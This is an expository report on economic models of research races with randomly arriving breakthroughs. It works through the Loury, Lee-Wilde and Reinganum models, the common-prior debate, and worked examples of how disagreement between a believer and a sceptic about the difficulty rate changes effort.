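# Research races in which the rivals disagree about how soon the breakthrough will come

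## What is a random-arrival research race, and what can the rivals disagree about?

In a research race, two or more parties spend money and effort trying to make the same discovery first, and the winner gets most or all of the reward. Patents are the textbook case, because a second firm that invents the same thing a month later may earn nothing from it. The sequencing of the human genome was also a research race. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, recounts that after Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply increased its pace.

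Economists have modelled research races since the late 1970s. In the most common family of models, the discovery arrives at random, and research effort makes an early arrival more likely. These models almost always assume that the rivals agree on how likely an early arrival is. Real rivals often disagree, as people in AI do about timelines. One laboratory may expect a breakthrough within five years while its competitor thinks fifty years is more plausible, and each may know what the other thinks. Whether such a disagreement makes the race more or less intense depends on what the two sides disagree about.

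### Random arrival

The central quantity is the *hazard rate*, h, the chance per unit of time that the breakthrough happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of success in the next very short interval is then h times the length of the interval. If h stays constant, the chance that the breakthrough has not happened by time t is e^(−ht). The waiting time then has an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1/h and a median of about 0.69/h, and the underlying process is called a Poisson process.

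If the hazard is 0.2 a year, the mean wait is 5 years and the median is about 3.5, because a few very long waits raise the average. The chance of a breakthrough within the first year is 18%, not 20%, because the hazard applies only until the breakthrough comes.

| Hazard per year | Mean wait | Median wait | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 years | 35 years | 2% | 18% |
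| 0.1 | 10 years | 6.9 years | 10% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 3.5 years | 18% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 1.4 years | 39% | 99% |

The mean wait is longer than the median, which matters when people state forecasts loosely. Even odds of a breakthrough within ten years imply a hazard of about 0.07 per year and a mean wait of more than fourteen years.

A constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that past failure does not change the chance of success. At a known hazard of 0.2 a year, the expected further wait is still five years after five fruitless years. (A player who is unsure of the rate will usually grow more pessimistic as the years pass.) This is a strong assumption for a race. Doraszelski stresses that in a memoryless race, the knowledge a firm has built up has no bearing on what it should do next. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues,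 1983) denies that such a contest is a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead.

Breakthrough times can also be modeled in other ways. Doraszelski's hazard rate has two parts, one proportional to current effort and one that rises with accumulated knowledge, and the memoryless race is the special case in which the second part is zero. In *Distributional Competition* (2026), each firm chooses an entire distribution of breakthrough times. But the exponential case is convenient for studying disagreement because a single number describes everything a player believes about timing, so two players can differ in that number alone.

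### Effort, prize and equilibrium

*Effort*, written x, is the rate at which a player spends resources on research. A player who exerts effort x has a hazard of λx, where λ is the *difficulty rate*, and a low λ means a hard problem. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) sets out a version in which each firm spends a lump sum at the start and then waits. In other versions, the firm chooses its effort afresh at every moment.

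If two rivals put in efforts x₁ and x₂, their hazards add, so the breakthrough comes at a total rate of λ(x₁ + x₂). Player 1's chance of getting there first is that player's share of the total effort, x₁/(x₁ + x₂), as in a raffle where each unit of effort is one ticket. Economists call this a Tullock contest, and *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces its use in patent races back to Loury's 1979 model. Because λ cancels out of this share, the difficulty of the problem affects when somebody wins but not either player's chance of winning.

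The *prize*, V, is the value of being first, and unless stated otherwise the loser gets nothing. Doraszelski also allows a smaller prize for the loser, to cover cases where rivals can partly imitate a patented invention.

*Discounting* represents impatience. At a discount rate of r, a prize of value V that arrives t years from now is worth e^(−rt)V today. If r is 5% a year, the prize is worth about 61% of V today if it arrives in ten years, and about 8% if it arrives in fifty.

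These pieces combine into a single expression. If both players hold their effort constant and the first pays a cost of c(x₁) per year, the race is worth

(λx₁V − c(x₁)) / (r + λx₁ + λx₂)

to the first player. The top line is the expected gain per year minus the cost per year. The bottom line is the speed at which that stream runs out, because the future counts for less and because at some point one of the two succeeds. Fudenberg and colleagues arrive at the same form for the final stage of a race between two equally matched firms.

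A player's *best response* is the effort that maximizes this value, given the rival's effort and the player's own beliefs. In a memoryless race, Doraszelski's condition is that the player adds effort until the last unit costs as much as λ times the gain from winning now, which is the prize minus the value of still being in the race. An *equilibrium* (short for Nash equilibrium) is a pair of efforts that are best responses to each other, so neither player wants to change.

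### Three things to disagree about

The *believer* is the player who assigns the higher hazard rate, and the *sceptic* is the one who assigns the lower. The belief that the breakthrough will come soon can rest on quite different claims.

The rivals may disagree about λ, the rate that reflects how difficult the problem is. This rate is a property of the problem, so its true value is the same for both rivals. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) gives a historical example of shared difficulty. In the 1980s, Japanese, American, British and European programmes all pursued "fifth generation" computers built on massive parallelism. All had abandoned the approach by the early 1990s, after the few machines they produced failed commercially.

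As an illustration not drawn from the literature, suppose each side exerts one unit of effort, and the believer thinks λ is 0.2 a year while the sceptic thinks it is 0.02. The believer then expects somebody to succeed in 2.5 years on average, and the sceptic expects it to take 25. Yet both put their own chance of winning at one half. They disagree about what the race is worth only because they discount the future. At a discount rate of 5% a year, and before costs, a half chance of the prize is worth 44% of V to the believer and 22% to the sceptic.

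Or they may disagree about μ, the *clock rate*. The rivals cannot influence when some breakthroughs arrive. Suppose two firms are waiting for a component that a separate industry makes cheaper every year, and the firm with the better product when the component becomes affordable will take the market. The firms' effort can change who is ahead on that day, but not when it comes. A disagreement about μ is therefore a disagreement about how long the laggard has to catch up, which averages five years at a clock rate of 0.2 and fifty years at 0.02.

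An outside observer can easily confuse λ and μ. A forecast of "five years" is equally consistent with a tractable problem that is steadily yielding to effort and with a breakthrough whose timing nobody controls. The two beliefs differ on how much an extra unit of effort would achieve.

Finally, the rivals may disagree about who is faster. Moscarini and Squintani split each firm's arrival rate into a common component, which they call the promise of the project, and a component particular to the firm, its efficiency at research. Two firms could agree about the promise and still each think itself more efficient. If both spend the same and each believes itself twice as fast as the other, each puts its own chance of winning at two thirds, so the two estimates add up to more than one.

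Yildiz's *Bargaining without a Common Prior* measures optimism between two bargainers by adding the probability that each assigns to its own success and subtracting one. Applied to a race, the measure is one third for the rivals who both think themselves faster, since they disagree about their shares of the prize. It is zero for the believer and the sceptic, who differ only about λ and so disagree only about when the prize will be won.

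### Different information, or different priors

Rivals can disagree for two reasons, which lead to different behaviour. They may have seen different evidence, or they may have seen the same evidence but reached different conclusions because they started from different *priors*, the probabilities a person holds before seeing any evidence. Most economic theory allows only the first reason, because it rests on the *common prior assumption* that everyone starts from the same probabilities and beliefs differ only because of different information.

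Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, give an example of two countries that share a prior but disagree about how likely country A is to win a war between them. Both start out believing that six states of the world are equally likely, and A wins in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. Country A's information narrows the possibilities to states 2 and 6, so it puts its chance of victory at one half. Country B's information narrows them only to states 2, 5 and 6, so it puts A's chance at one third.

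Suppose the two countries now tell each other their numbers, a step the published example does not include. Country A would say "one half" only if it had narrowed the possible states to 2 and 6. B can work this out, so it rules out state 5 and also moves to one half. A learns nothing new from B's number and keeps its own. They now agree, although neither has revealed any of its evidence.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are *common knowledge* (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end), then those probabilities are equal. He summarized this by saying that people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree."

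In a research race, what a player learns from its rival's behaviour depends on whether they disagree because they have different information or because they have different priors. Moscarini and Squintani study two firms that each hold private evidence about the arrival rate and see only whether the other is still in the race. Staying in is then good news about the project, since a firm with poor evidence would have left. When one firm quits, the survivor learns how weak the other's evidence was, and may quit at once and wish it had left earlier. With *heterogeneous priors*, meaning beliefs that differ without any difference in information, the sceptic already knows why the believer is investing heavily, so it learns nothing about the project from the investment.

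Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let tastes vary from person to person but not probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each individual. He thought perhaps the most compelling argument against assuming common priors came from Aumann's theorem, which implies that people with common priors could never openly disagree. Since people who seem rational openly disagree all the time, the argument goes, the assumption must miss something important.

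Persistent public disagreement between rivals does not prove that their priors differ. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* shows that Aumann's proof needs more than a shared prior. For instance, it must also be common knowledge which prior the parties share and that both update by the rules of probability. If any one of several such conditions fails, two people with the same prior can keep disagreeing openly.

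Fey and Ramsay also object to differing priors, asking what a prior could represent if education, culture and experience all count as information. To them, saying that nations fight because their priors differ is about as informative as saying that nations fight because they like to. This is a fair objection to using differing priors to explain why a disagreement exists, but a much weaker one when the disagreement is taken as given and the question is how it affects effort. For that question, heterogeneous priors are the cleaner assumption because they remove every motive to bluff, to conceal, or to read meaning into a rival's spending. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, following Morris, rightly rejects the charge that anything can happen without a common prior. Two players who each hold one fixed number for λ still have definite best responses.

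### Equilibrium between players who know they disagree

Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, define the equilibrium that fits this case. Players are right about each other's strategies but disagree about "Nature", the part of the game that no player controls. In a race, that part is the arrival rate, λ. Each rival takes the other's actual effort as given and calculates the value of the race using its own estimate of λ, which is 0.2 for the believer and 0.02 for the sceptic. The rivals are in equilibrium when neither expects to gain by changing its own effort.

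Yildiz gives a simple example of such reasoning. Two players can split a dollar today or wait until tomorrow, when only, say, 80 cents will be left and whoever gets to make the offer will take all of it. Each is certain of making that offer and knows that the other is just as certain of making it. Each therefore demands at least 80 cents today. One dollar cannot cover both demands, so they wait, as both foresaw.

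Dekel and colleagues are wary of equilibrium with lasting disagreement. If players learn one another's strategies by playing repeatedly, they will usually learn about Nature from the same experience, and their disagreement should fade. The concept therefore needs special circumstances, such as a game in which everyone can observe actions but nobody can observe payoffs. A race for a one-off breakthrough comes fairly close if spending and hiring are visible, because the rivals can see each other's effort for years before they learn much about the arrival rate from the breakthrough itself. The concept would be harder to defend if the race were run in secret.

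The rivals' beliefs need not be correct for the strategic analysis. Yildiz remarks that it does not require an "objective" probability, because players act on what they believe. But who wins, and how long it takes, depends on the efforts they choose and on the true rate, which may match the believer's estimate, the sceptic's or neither.

Suppose, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic rather than derived from a model, that the believer exerts three units of effort and the sceptic one. The believer expects a breakthrough in 1.25 years on average and the sceptic in 12.5. If λ is actually 0.05, the mean wait is 5 years. If it is 0.005, the mean wait is 50 years, far longer than even the sceptic expected. The believer wins three times in four in both cases, because λ does not affect the odds of winning. If the rivals instead disagree about their relative speed, each one's chance of winning depends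 on their true speeds. Two rivals who each claim a two-thirds chance of winning cannot both be right, and if they are equally fast and exert equal effort, each wins half the time.

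## How hard do rivals race when they agree on the hazard rate?

*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) is unusually open about assuming that the rivals agree. The chance of success in its model may be objective or "a subjective distribution upon which all players agree." The agreed case is the baseline for any study of disagreement because it shows how a player's effort responds to the difficulty rate λ and to the rival's effort. Economists writing between 1979 and 1982 reached opposite conclusions about the response to rivals because they made different assumptions about when firms pay for their research.

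### Paying up front

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each of n identical firms pays a lump sum at the start, such as the cost of a purpose-built laboratory. The payment buys a constant hazard rate for as long as the race lasts, and the firm gets none of the money back, even if a rival wins on the second day.

Take the simplest version, with two players and a hazard of λx for a payment of x. Player i's expected discounted prize is λx_iV / (r + λx_i + λx_j). Dividing top and bottom by λ and subtracting the payment gives

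V·x_i / (r/λ + x_i + x_j) − x_i

An extra unit of effort raises the expected prize by V(r/λ + x_j) / (r/λ + x_i + x_j)² and costs exactly one. Setting the two equal gives the best response:

x_i = √(V(r/λ + x_j)) − r/λ − x_j

If r/λ + x_j is larger than V, the formula is negative and the player does best to stay out. So if the problem is hard enough, no player enters, even one without a rival.

A firm's best response rises with its rival's effort until r/λ + x_j equals V/4, then falls. Loury's general condition has the same form. A firm raises its effort in response to more rivalry only if its own hazard is larger than its rivals' combined hazard plus the discount rate. Identical firms that spend equally can never satisfy that condition, since each firm's hazard is at most the combined hazard of the others. So once two firms are racing, a further entrant makes each of them spend less. Total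 spending still rises, under a stability condition that Loury considers reasonable, so the invention comes sooner on average.

Loury also found that each firm spends more than would be best for the firms together, because it ignores the loss its effort inflicts on the others. Too many firms also enter. If research has increasing returns at small scale, entry continues until every firm is too small to use its research capacity efficiently.

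Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also concluded that the market may pursue research too fast, while taking too little risk. They found that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly past the social optimum, whereas competition in the existing product market lowers it relative to monopoly. Dasgupta and Stiglitz also analysed a race with no randomness, which Reinganum (1989), in *The Timing Of Innovation Research Development And Diffusion*, likens to an auction in which each bid buys a date of invention.

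### Time as a third contestant

If r/λ were zero, the up-front race would be a Tullock contest, in which each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Two identical players would each spend V/4, so together they would spend half the value of the prize.

When r/λ is positive, discounting affects the rivals' expected winnings as if a third entrant held a fixed r/λ tickets. Discounting at 5% a year has the same effect on the expected value of the prize as a 5% yearly chance that the prize disappears before anyone claims it. A win by the third entrant represents the prize disappearing first. The third entrant holds more tickets when the players are more impatient or the problem is harder.

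As an illustration not taken from the literature, suppose V = 1 and r = 0.05. When λ = 0.5, time has 0.1 tickets in the raffle and each player buys 0.243, so time's share is 17%. When λ = 0.1, the problem is harder. Time then has 0.5 tickets and each player buys only 0.155, so time's share is 62%, and each player faces more than three times as many tickets from time as from the other player.

*The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) identifies the conditions under which a patent race and a Tullock contest are strategically equivalent, meaning that players face the same incentives in both, so an equilibrium of one is an equilibrium of the other. Economists can therefore apply findings about lobbying and other contests to patent races, and vice versa. The payoff above also fits a raffle with two entrants, provided that the prize grows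 in value with total effort, because more effort brings the discovery forward and the prize is then discounted less.

In the raffle, where players pay up front, a higher λ does not always make a player spend more. If both players think the problem is easier, both spend more in equilibrium, up to a limit of V/4 each. But a single player facing a fixed, weak rival may spend less when λ rises, because fewer tickets are now enough to offset the effect of delay.

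### Paying for as long as the race lasts

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, kept most of Loury's model but changed how firms pay. In their version, a firm pays a fixed entry cost and then x per year until any firm succeeds. Salaries and rented computers fit this description better than a purpose-built laboratory does.

That change overturned two of Loury's four main conclusions. Each firm now spends more when it has more rivals, and the finding about inefficiently small firms no longer holds in general. The findings of over-investment and excessive entry still hold.

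Reinganum attributes the reversal to how a new rival affects a firm's expected cost. A new rival reduces the firm's expected prize whether the cost is sunk or a flow. It doesn't change a sunk cost, but it reduces the expected total of a flow cost because the race ends sooner and the firm pays for less time. Reinganum thinks the flow version is more reasonable, since real firms can and would stop work after losing.

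A quadratic cost makes the pay-as-you-go case easy to solve. Let effort x cost x²/2 per year, so that doubling the effort doubles the hazard but quadruples the bill. Player i maximizes

(λx_iV − x_i²/2) / (r + λ(x_i + x_j))

At the best effort, a small change in x_i leaves this fraction unchanged. Differentiating gives

(λV − x_i)(r + λ(x_i + x_j)) = λ(λx_iV − x_i²/2)

Now divide by λ and write A for x_j + r/λ, the rival's effort plus time's tickets. After cancelling, x_i² + 2Ax_i − 2λVA = 0 remains, and its positive root is the best response:

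x_i = √(A² + 2λVA) − A

This effort always rises with the rival's effort. Its slope in A is (A + λV)/√(A² + 2λVA) − 1, which is positive because (A + λV)² exceeds A² + 2λVA by λ²V². When the rival works harder, staying in the race is worth less, so winning now brings a larger gain.

But effort never exceeds λV. It approaches that limit when the rival is so strong that the race is worth almost nothing to a firm, because the firm then gains almost the whole prize by winning.

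Effort also rises with λ. Written out in full, the equation for the best response is

x_i² + 2(x_j + r/λ)x_i = 2V(λx_j + r)

A higher λ makes the left side smaller and the right side larger at any given x_i, so x_i has to rise to make them equal again. Unlike in the up-front race, this effect of λ holds whatever the rival does.

Here, a higher discount rate unexpectedly increases effort by raising A. An impatient player cares less about the future of the race and so has less to lose by ending it soon. In the up-front race between two equals, a higher discount rate lowers effort, because the players pay the full cost at the start and the prize comes later.

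The next table shows illustrative solutions of the two simple models, one for each way of paying, with V = 1, r = 0.05 and λ = 0.5. Effort is a single payment in one model and a yearly rate in the other, so the meaningful comparison is down each column.

| Number of players | Up front: effort of each | Up front: mean wait | Pay-as-you-go: effort of each | Pay-as-you-go: mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
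| 1 | 0.216 | 9.2 years | 0.232 | 8.6 years |
| 2 | 0.243 | 4.1 years | 0.359 | 2.8 years |
| 3 | 0.204 | 3.3 years | 0.409 | 1.6 years |

Adding a second player raises effort in both races, but adding a third lowers each player's effort in the up-front race and raises it in the other. This is consistent with Loury, whose result that effort falls as firms are added applies once at least two firms are racing. In both models, an extra player makes the discovery come sooner.

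### Effort that can change over time

In Loury's model, each firm chooses its research effort once. In Reinganum's *Dynamic games of innovation* (1981) and the 1982 paper, each firm can vary its effort from moment to moment in response to the date and to everyone's accumulated knowledge. The 1981 paper covers the case where research findings are a public good, and the 1982 paper covers the case where each firm keeps its findings to itself.

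Reinganum's 1982 model has n identical firms, quadratic costs and a final date T, which she calls "Doomsday". A firm that has not succeeded by then concludes that the innovation is infeasible and gives up. Under perfect patent protection, effort rises with the prize, with λ and, as Lee and Wilde also found, with the number of rivals. Effort also rises steadily as the final date approaches, and a later final date lowers effort at any given time.

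Reinganum contrasts this with the work of Kamien and Schwartz, who had found that strong rivalry could slow a firm down. In their model, a firm treats rival invention as an outside risk that its own choices cannot affect. Reinganum suggests that the results may differ because this model leaves out strategic responses.

Firms can observe each other and may condition their effort on accumulated knowledge, but in equilibrium their effort depends only on the date. They don't use tactics such as a burst of spending to frighten the rival or a promise to keep going. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that because the race is memoryless, committing to a plan in advance makes no difference. Reinganum warns that the result is special to the exponential distribution, and it fails in races with several steps, where a player can be ahead.

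The rise in effort over time is partly an artefact of the model's setup. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski 2008) attributes it to the final date and to payoffs in which firms discount their costs but not the prize. If there is no final date and firms discount both, effort stays constant, as in Lee and Wilde. With no final date, each of two firms in Reinganum's model starts at an effort of ⅔λV, which is also the solution of the pay-as-you-go formula when the discount rate is zero. With three firms the fraction is ⅘, and it approaches one as the number of firms grows.

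### One agreed case in full

Suppose two identical players pay as they go, with V = 1 and r = 0.05, and both know λ. In equilibrium they exert the same effort x. Putting x_i = x_j = x into the equation for the best response gives

3x² + 2(r/λ − λV)x − 2rV = 0

At λ = 0.5, r/λ is 0.1 and λV is 0.5, so the equation is 3x² − 0.8x − 0.1 = 0 and x = 0.359. At λ = 0.1, r/λ is 0.5 and λV is 0.1, so the equation is 3x² + 0.8x − 0.1 = 0 and x = 0.093.

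| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of a player with no rival | 0.232 | 0.092 |
| Effort of each of two rivals | 0.359 | 0.093 |
| Upper limit on effort, λV | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Racing intensity (sum of the efforts) | 0.719 | 0.185 |
| Mean wait for the breakthrough | 2.8 years | 54 years |
| Value of the race to each rival | 0.281 | 0.073 |
| Effort of each if they maximized their joint value | 0.179 | 0.085 |

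The breakthrough comes about nineteen times as fast on the easier problem, because the problem is five times as easy and the rivals put in almost four times as much effort. Cost rises with the square of effort, so yearly spending is fifteen times as high.

When both players recognize a rise in λ, each works harder because the odds are better and because the rival is also working harder. Suppose λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 but the rival's effort stays at its old equilibrium level of 0.093. A player's best response then rises from 0.093 to 0.287. The rival has the same reason to do more, and after each reacts to the other's increase, both settle at 0.359. Nearly three quarters of the rise therefore comes directly from the better odds, and the rest from rivalry. When only one side believes in the higher λ, only that side responds to the better odds, and the other changes its effort only in response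 to its rival.

How much a rival matters depends heavily on λ. At λ = 0.5, a lone player exerts effort of 0.232, and an equal rival raises this by 55%. At λ = 0.1, an equal rival raises effort by only about 1%, and even an infinitely strong rival could raise it by only 9%, from 0.092 to the limit of 0.1. A player who thinks the problem is very hard places so little value on continuing the race that a competitor can take little away. In this model, then, two players who agree that the breakthrough is remote each exert nearly the same effort as they would alone.

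### Is the extra effort wasted?

In this literature, over-investment usually means more effort than would maximize the rivals' joint profit. In the worked case at λ = 0.5, each rival exerts twice the joint optimum, and competition reduces the joint value of the race by about 12%. At λ = 0.1, each exerts 9% more than the joint optimum, and the loss is about 0.5%. In Doraszelski's own example, with λ = 1, r = 0.05 and a prize of about 0.23, each firm exerts effort of 0.1667, compared with a joint optimum of 0.0853. That race lasts three years on average, while cooperating firms would take nearly six.

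Joint profit leaves out the gains to consumers and other researchers, so effort that is excessive for the firms could still be too low for everyone else. Doraszelski cites estimates by Mansfield and colleagues for 17 industrial innovations, in which the median return was 56% for society and 25% for the innovating firm. But Doraszelski also notes that firms sometimes surround an invention with patents mainly to block competitors, and research for that purpose can be a net loss to society.

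Some duplication is useful because two independent attempts are more likely to succeed than one. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* accepts this but finds that competition may still produce too much of it. When too many firms enter, the industry can do too much research even though each firm does less than society would want. In Sah and Stiglitz's model in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, by contrast, the number of projects and the effort put into each do not depend on the number of firms, and the market does too little research. According to *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025), more recent work treats the effect of competition on innovation as dependent on context. The finding that competition speeds up research therefore applies to particular kinds of race, including the pay-as-you-go race with a winner-take-all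 prize.

Doraszelski shows that when the loser also receives a prize, a firm responds to more effort from its rival with more of its own only if the loser's prize is smaller than the value of still being in the race. If the loser's prize is larger, each firm benefits from its rival's effort and prefers to let the rival do the work, so there is too little research. In the example above, if winner and loser both receive 0.23, each firm exerts effort of 0.0726, while the joint optimum is 0.1290.

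Easy imitation can even reverse the effect of λ. When the imitator earns as much as the inventor, the firms in Reinganum's model work harder if the problem is more difficult, for most of the period before the final date. They never stop working altogether, because a firm that only waits to imitate gets nothing to copy if its rival also fails to succeed by that date.

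## What happens to effort when one side thinks the breakthrough is near and the other doubts it?

In a race where the rivals pay as they go, a believer facing a sceptic works less hard than one facing another believer. The sceptic works about as hard as it would against another sceptic. Their race is much less intense than one between two believers, though more intense than one between two sceptics. A sceptic that has to pay up front cuts back when it faces a believer, and may stay out altogether. If coming second brings a loss of its own, the sceptic works noticeably harder.

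These results come from worked examples made for this report, which give each player its own λ in the standard best-response formulas and solve for the equilibrium. Several published models come close, but none appears to cover rivals who openly hold different fixed estimates of a shared difficulty rate.

### Published models that come close

Economic models of races of uncertain difficulty usually give both firms the same starting beliefs. Moscarini and Squintani describe a model by Choi in which the arrival rate is uncertain and both firms start from a commonly known prior, and an extension by Malueg and Tsutsui that also lets the firms vary their effort.

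In other models, one firm has better information than its rival. In *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019), an established firm knows more than a startup about whether an innovation is feasible. The model has an equilibrium in which the startup wins more often and earns more, and this is the only equilibrium outcome when the information gap is large. But the startup knows it is less informed, whereas a sceptic with a different prior does not believe it is.

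*Dynamic R&D Competition Under Information Asymmetry* (Sarıkaya, 2011) studies firms whose actual hazard rates differ. At the start, one firm does not know whether its rival's research is efficient or inefficient, but it finds out after the first investments. Once either firm has completed the first of two stages, the firm with the higher hazard rate invests more, whether it is ahead or behind.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024) model open disagreement in contests in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*. They assume that each player trusts its own view, knows the rival's view and considers it mistaken. A model of a race between a believer and a sceptic needs the same assumption. But the players in the paper disagree about their own abilities, which is closer to overrating one's own speed than to disagreeing about how hard the breakthrough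 is for both.

Englmaier (2010), in *Commitment in R&D Tournaments via Strategic Delegation to Overoptimistic Managers*, instead assumes that each manager believes the contest favours his own firm and that the rival manager agrees. Englmaier acknowledges that this assumption conflicts with Aumann's theorem. Under it, the managers also misread each other, whereas a believer and a sceptic who know they disagree can predict each other's effort correctly.

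Two models of a race for advanced AI also address differing beliefs, though not about timing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) considers rivals who each think their own safety measures are better than the other's. This belief raises each side's gain from deploying first by the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the perceived difference in the chance of avoiding one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the harm from an unaligned superintelligence as an objective number and leaves differing beliefs about it to future work.

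### Solving the race with two values of λ

This example uses the pay-as-you-go race with quadratic costs, a prize of V = 1 and a discount rate of r = 0.05. The believer thinks λ is 0.5 and the sceptic thinks it is 0.1. Each knows the other's estimate, and neither changes its mind as the years pass without success. Each can therefore keep its effort constant, as when the rivals agree.

Write x_b for the believer's effort and x_s for the sceptic's. The best response is √(A² + 2λVA) − A, where A is the rival's effort plus r/λ. Each player fills in its own λ. For the believer, A is x_s + 0.1, and for the sceptic it is x_b + 0.5, so the two equations are

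x_b = √((x_s + 0.1)² + (x_s + 0.1)) − (x_s + 0.1)

x_s = √((x_b + 0.5)² + 0.2(x_b + 0.5)) − (x_b + 0.5)

The simplest way to solve them is to let the players respond to each other in turn. If the sceptic starts at 0.093, its effort against a fellow sceptic, the believer's best response is 0.287. The sceptic's best response to that is 0.094, and the believer's is then 0.287 again, so the efforts have already settled.

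The believer would have exerted an effort of 0.359 against another believer, so facing a sceptic lowers the believer's effort by 20%. The sceptic exerts less than 2% more effort against a believer than it would against another sceptic.

The believer supplies three quarters of the total effort and so has a 75% chance of winning. The sceptic agrees with this figure, because λ cancels out of the odds. But the believer expects either side to succeed in 5.2 years on average, while the sceptic expects 26.

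A sceptic differs from a slow rival. Suppose the players agreed that a unit of effort produced a hazard of 0.5 for one firm and only 0.1 for the other, a real difference of the kind Sarıkaya studies. The fast firm would then exert 0.246 and the slow firm 0.097, and the fast firm would win 93% of the time. The believer works harder than this fast firm because it thinks each unit of the sceptic's effort is as likely to succeed as its own, even though the sceptic isn't trying very hard.

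### Why the believer eases off and the sceptic hardly moves

A player's effort depends on how much more it would gain by winning now than by staying in the race. For the sceptic, that gain is nearly the same against either opponent, at 93% of the prize against another sceptic and 94% against the believer.

The sceptic also thinks the believer is largely wasting its money. When the believer raises its effort from 0.093 to 0.287, the sceptic estimates that its own annual chance of losing rises by about 2 percentage points. A believer in the sceptic's position would estimate a rise of nearly 10 points.

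The believer has much more to lose than the sceptic. Staying in the race is worth 28% of the prize to the believer against another believer, and 43% against the sceptic. Winning at once is therefore a smaller gain against the sceptic, so the believer can work less hard. Near the equilibrium, an extra unit of effort from the sceptic would raise the believer's effort by about 0.44 units, while an extra unit from the believer would raise the sceptic's by only 0.006.

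If the sceptic has deeper doubts, the believer exerts almost the same effort as it would without a rival. Against a sceptic who thinks λ is 0.02, the believer's effort is 0.247, compared with 0.232 when it is alone.

The sceptic's indifference depends partly on impatience. At a discount rate of 1% instead of 5%, a distant prize is worth more, so the sceptic has more to lose. Its effort then rises by 8%, from 0.082 to 0.088, when it faces a believer rather than another sceptic.

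In the example, both sides also value the prize equally. But someone who doubts that a technology will arrive soon may also doubt that it will be worth much. If the sceptic values the prize half as much as the believer does, the sceptic's effort falls to 0.048 and the believer's to 0.264.

Disagreement has nearly the opposite effect on teammates. *The Disagreement Dividend* (Bonomi 2023) models two colleagues who work on the same project for two periods and benefit from each other's success. The optimist thinks that effort e produces a breakthrough with probability e, and the sceptic thinks the project is hopeless. An early breakthrough would persuade the sceptic to start working, so the optimist works harder in the first period than if both were optimists.

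In Bonomi's simplest version, a breakthrough is worth R, effort e costs ce²/2, and each player gains β times the other's output. An optimist's effort is R/c if the other player is also an optimist and (R/c)(1 + βR/c) if the other player is a sceptic. If we take R = 1, c = 4 and β = 1 as an illustration, the optimist's effort is 0.25 with another optimist and 0.3125 with a sceptic.

Bonomi points out that players have no motive to persuade each other when each is better off if the others fail. A believer in a race therefore does not want to persuade its rival, and in a one-step race it could not benefit from doing so anyway, because the first breakthrough ends the contest. Only the strategic effect remains, and it makes the believer reduce its effort.

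### Does disagreement calm the race?

The answer depends on what the disagreement replaces. The next table compares the believer and the sceptic with pairs of rivals who agree.

| Beliefs about λ | Effort of each | Racing intensity | Mean wait if λ is really 0.5 | Mean wait if λ is really 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.5 | 0.359 | 0.719 | 2.8 years | 14 years |
| Both 0.3 | 0.232 | 0.465 | 4.3 years | 22 years |
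| **0.5 and 0.1** | **0.287 and 0.094** | **0.382** | **5.2 years** | **26 years** |
| Both 0.224 | 0.183 | 0.365 | 5.5 years | 27 years |
| Both 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.287 | 7.0 years | 35 years |
| Both 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.185 | 11 years | 54 years |

In the pay-as-you-go race, the intensity under disagreement always falls between that of two believers and that of two sceptics. If one player becomes more optimistic, it works harder, and its rival then works at least a little harder too.

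In this example, which starts from two sceptics, converting the second raises the racing intensity more than converting the first. The first conversion adds 0.196. The second adds another 0.337, because the second convert raises its own effort by 0.265 and the first responds with a further 0.072.

The effect of disagreement itself, apart from the players' average optimism, depends on how we average their beliefs, and there is more than one reasonable way to do so. The arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 0.1 is 0.3, and two players who both held that estimate would exert 0.465 in total. Compared with that, disagreement reduces total effort by 18%. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 0.224. Two players who both held that estimate would exert 0.365, so by this measure disagreement raises total effort by about 5%.

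Forecasters average dates more often than rates. With one unit of effort, the believer expects a wait of 2 years and the sceptic a wait of 10. The average is 6 years, which corresponds to a λ of 0.167. Two players who agreed on that forecast would exert a combined effort of 0.287, so disagreement raises the intensity by a third relative to this benchmark.

To see what happens when beliefs about productivity spread apart, it is natural to hold their arithmetic mean fixed. With a mean of 0.3, wider disagreement steadily reduces the intensity. It is 0.465 when the players agree, 0.446 when they believe 0.4 and 0.2, and 0.382 when they believe 0.5 and 0.1. If one player believes 0.6 and the other thinks the breakthrough is impossible, only the first player works, and the intensity is 0.244.

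Total effort also depends on whether the rivals know that they disagree. Suppose each wrongly assumes, as Englmaier's managers do, that the other shares its view. The believer then exerts 0.359 and the sceptic 0.093, for a total of 0.452, about 18% more than when they disagree openly. Learning the rival's true view would lead the believer to exert less effort but would barely change the sceptic's. The mistake would probably not last long if they could see each other's spending.

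### Who gains when one side turns out to be right

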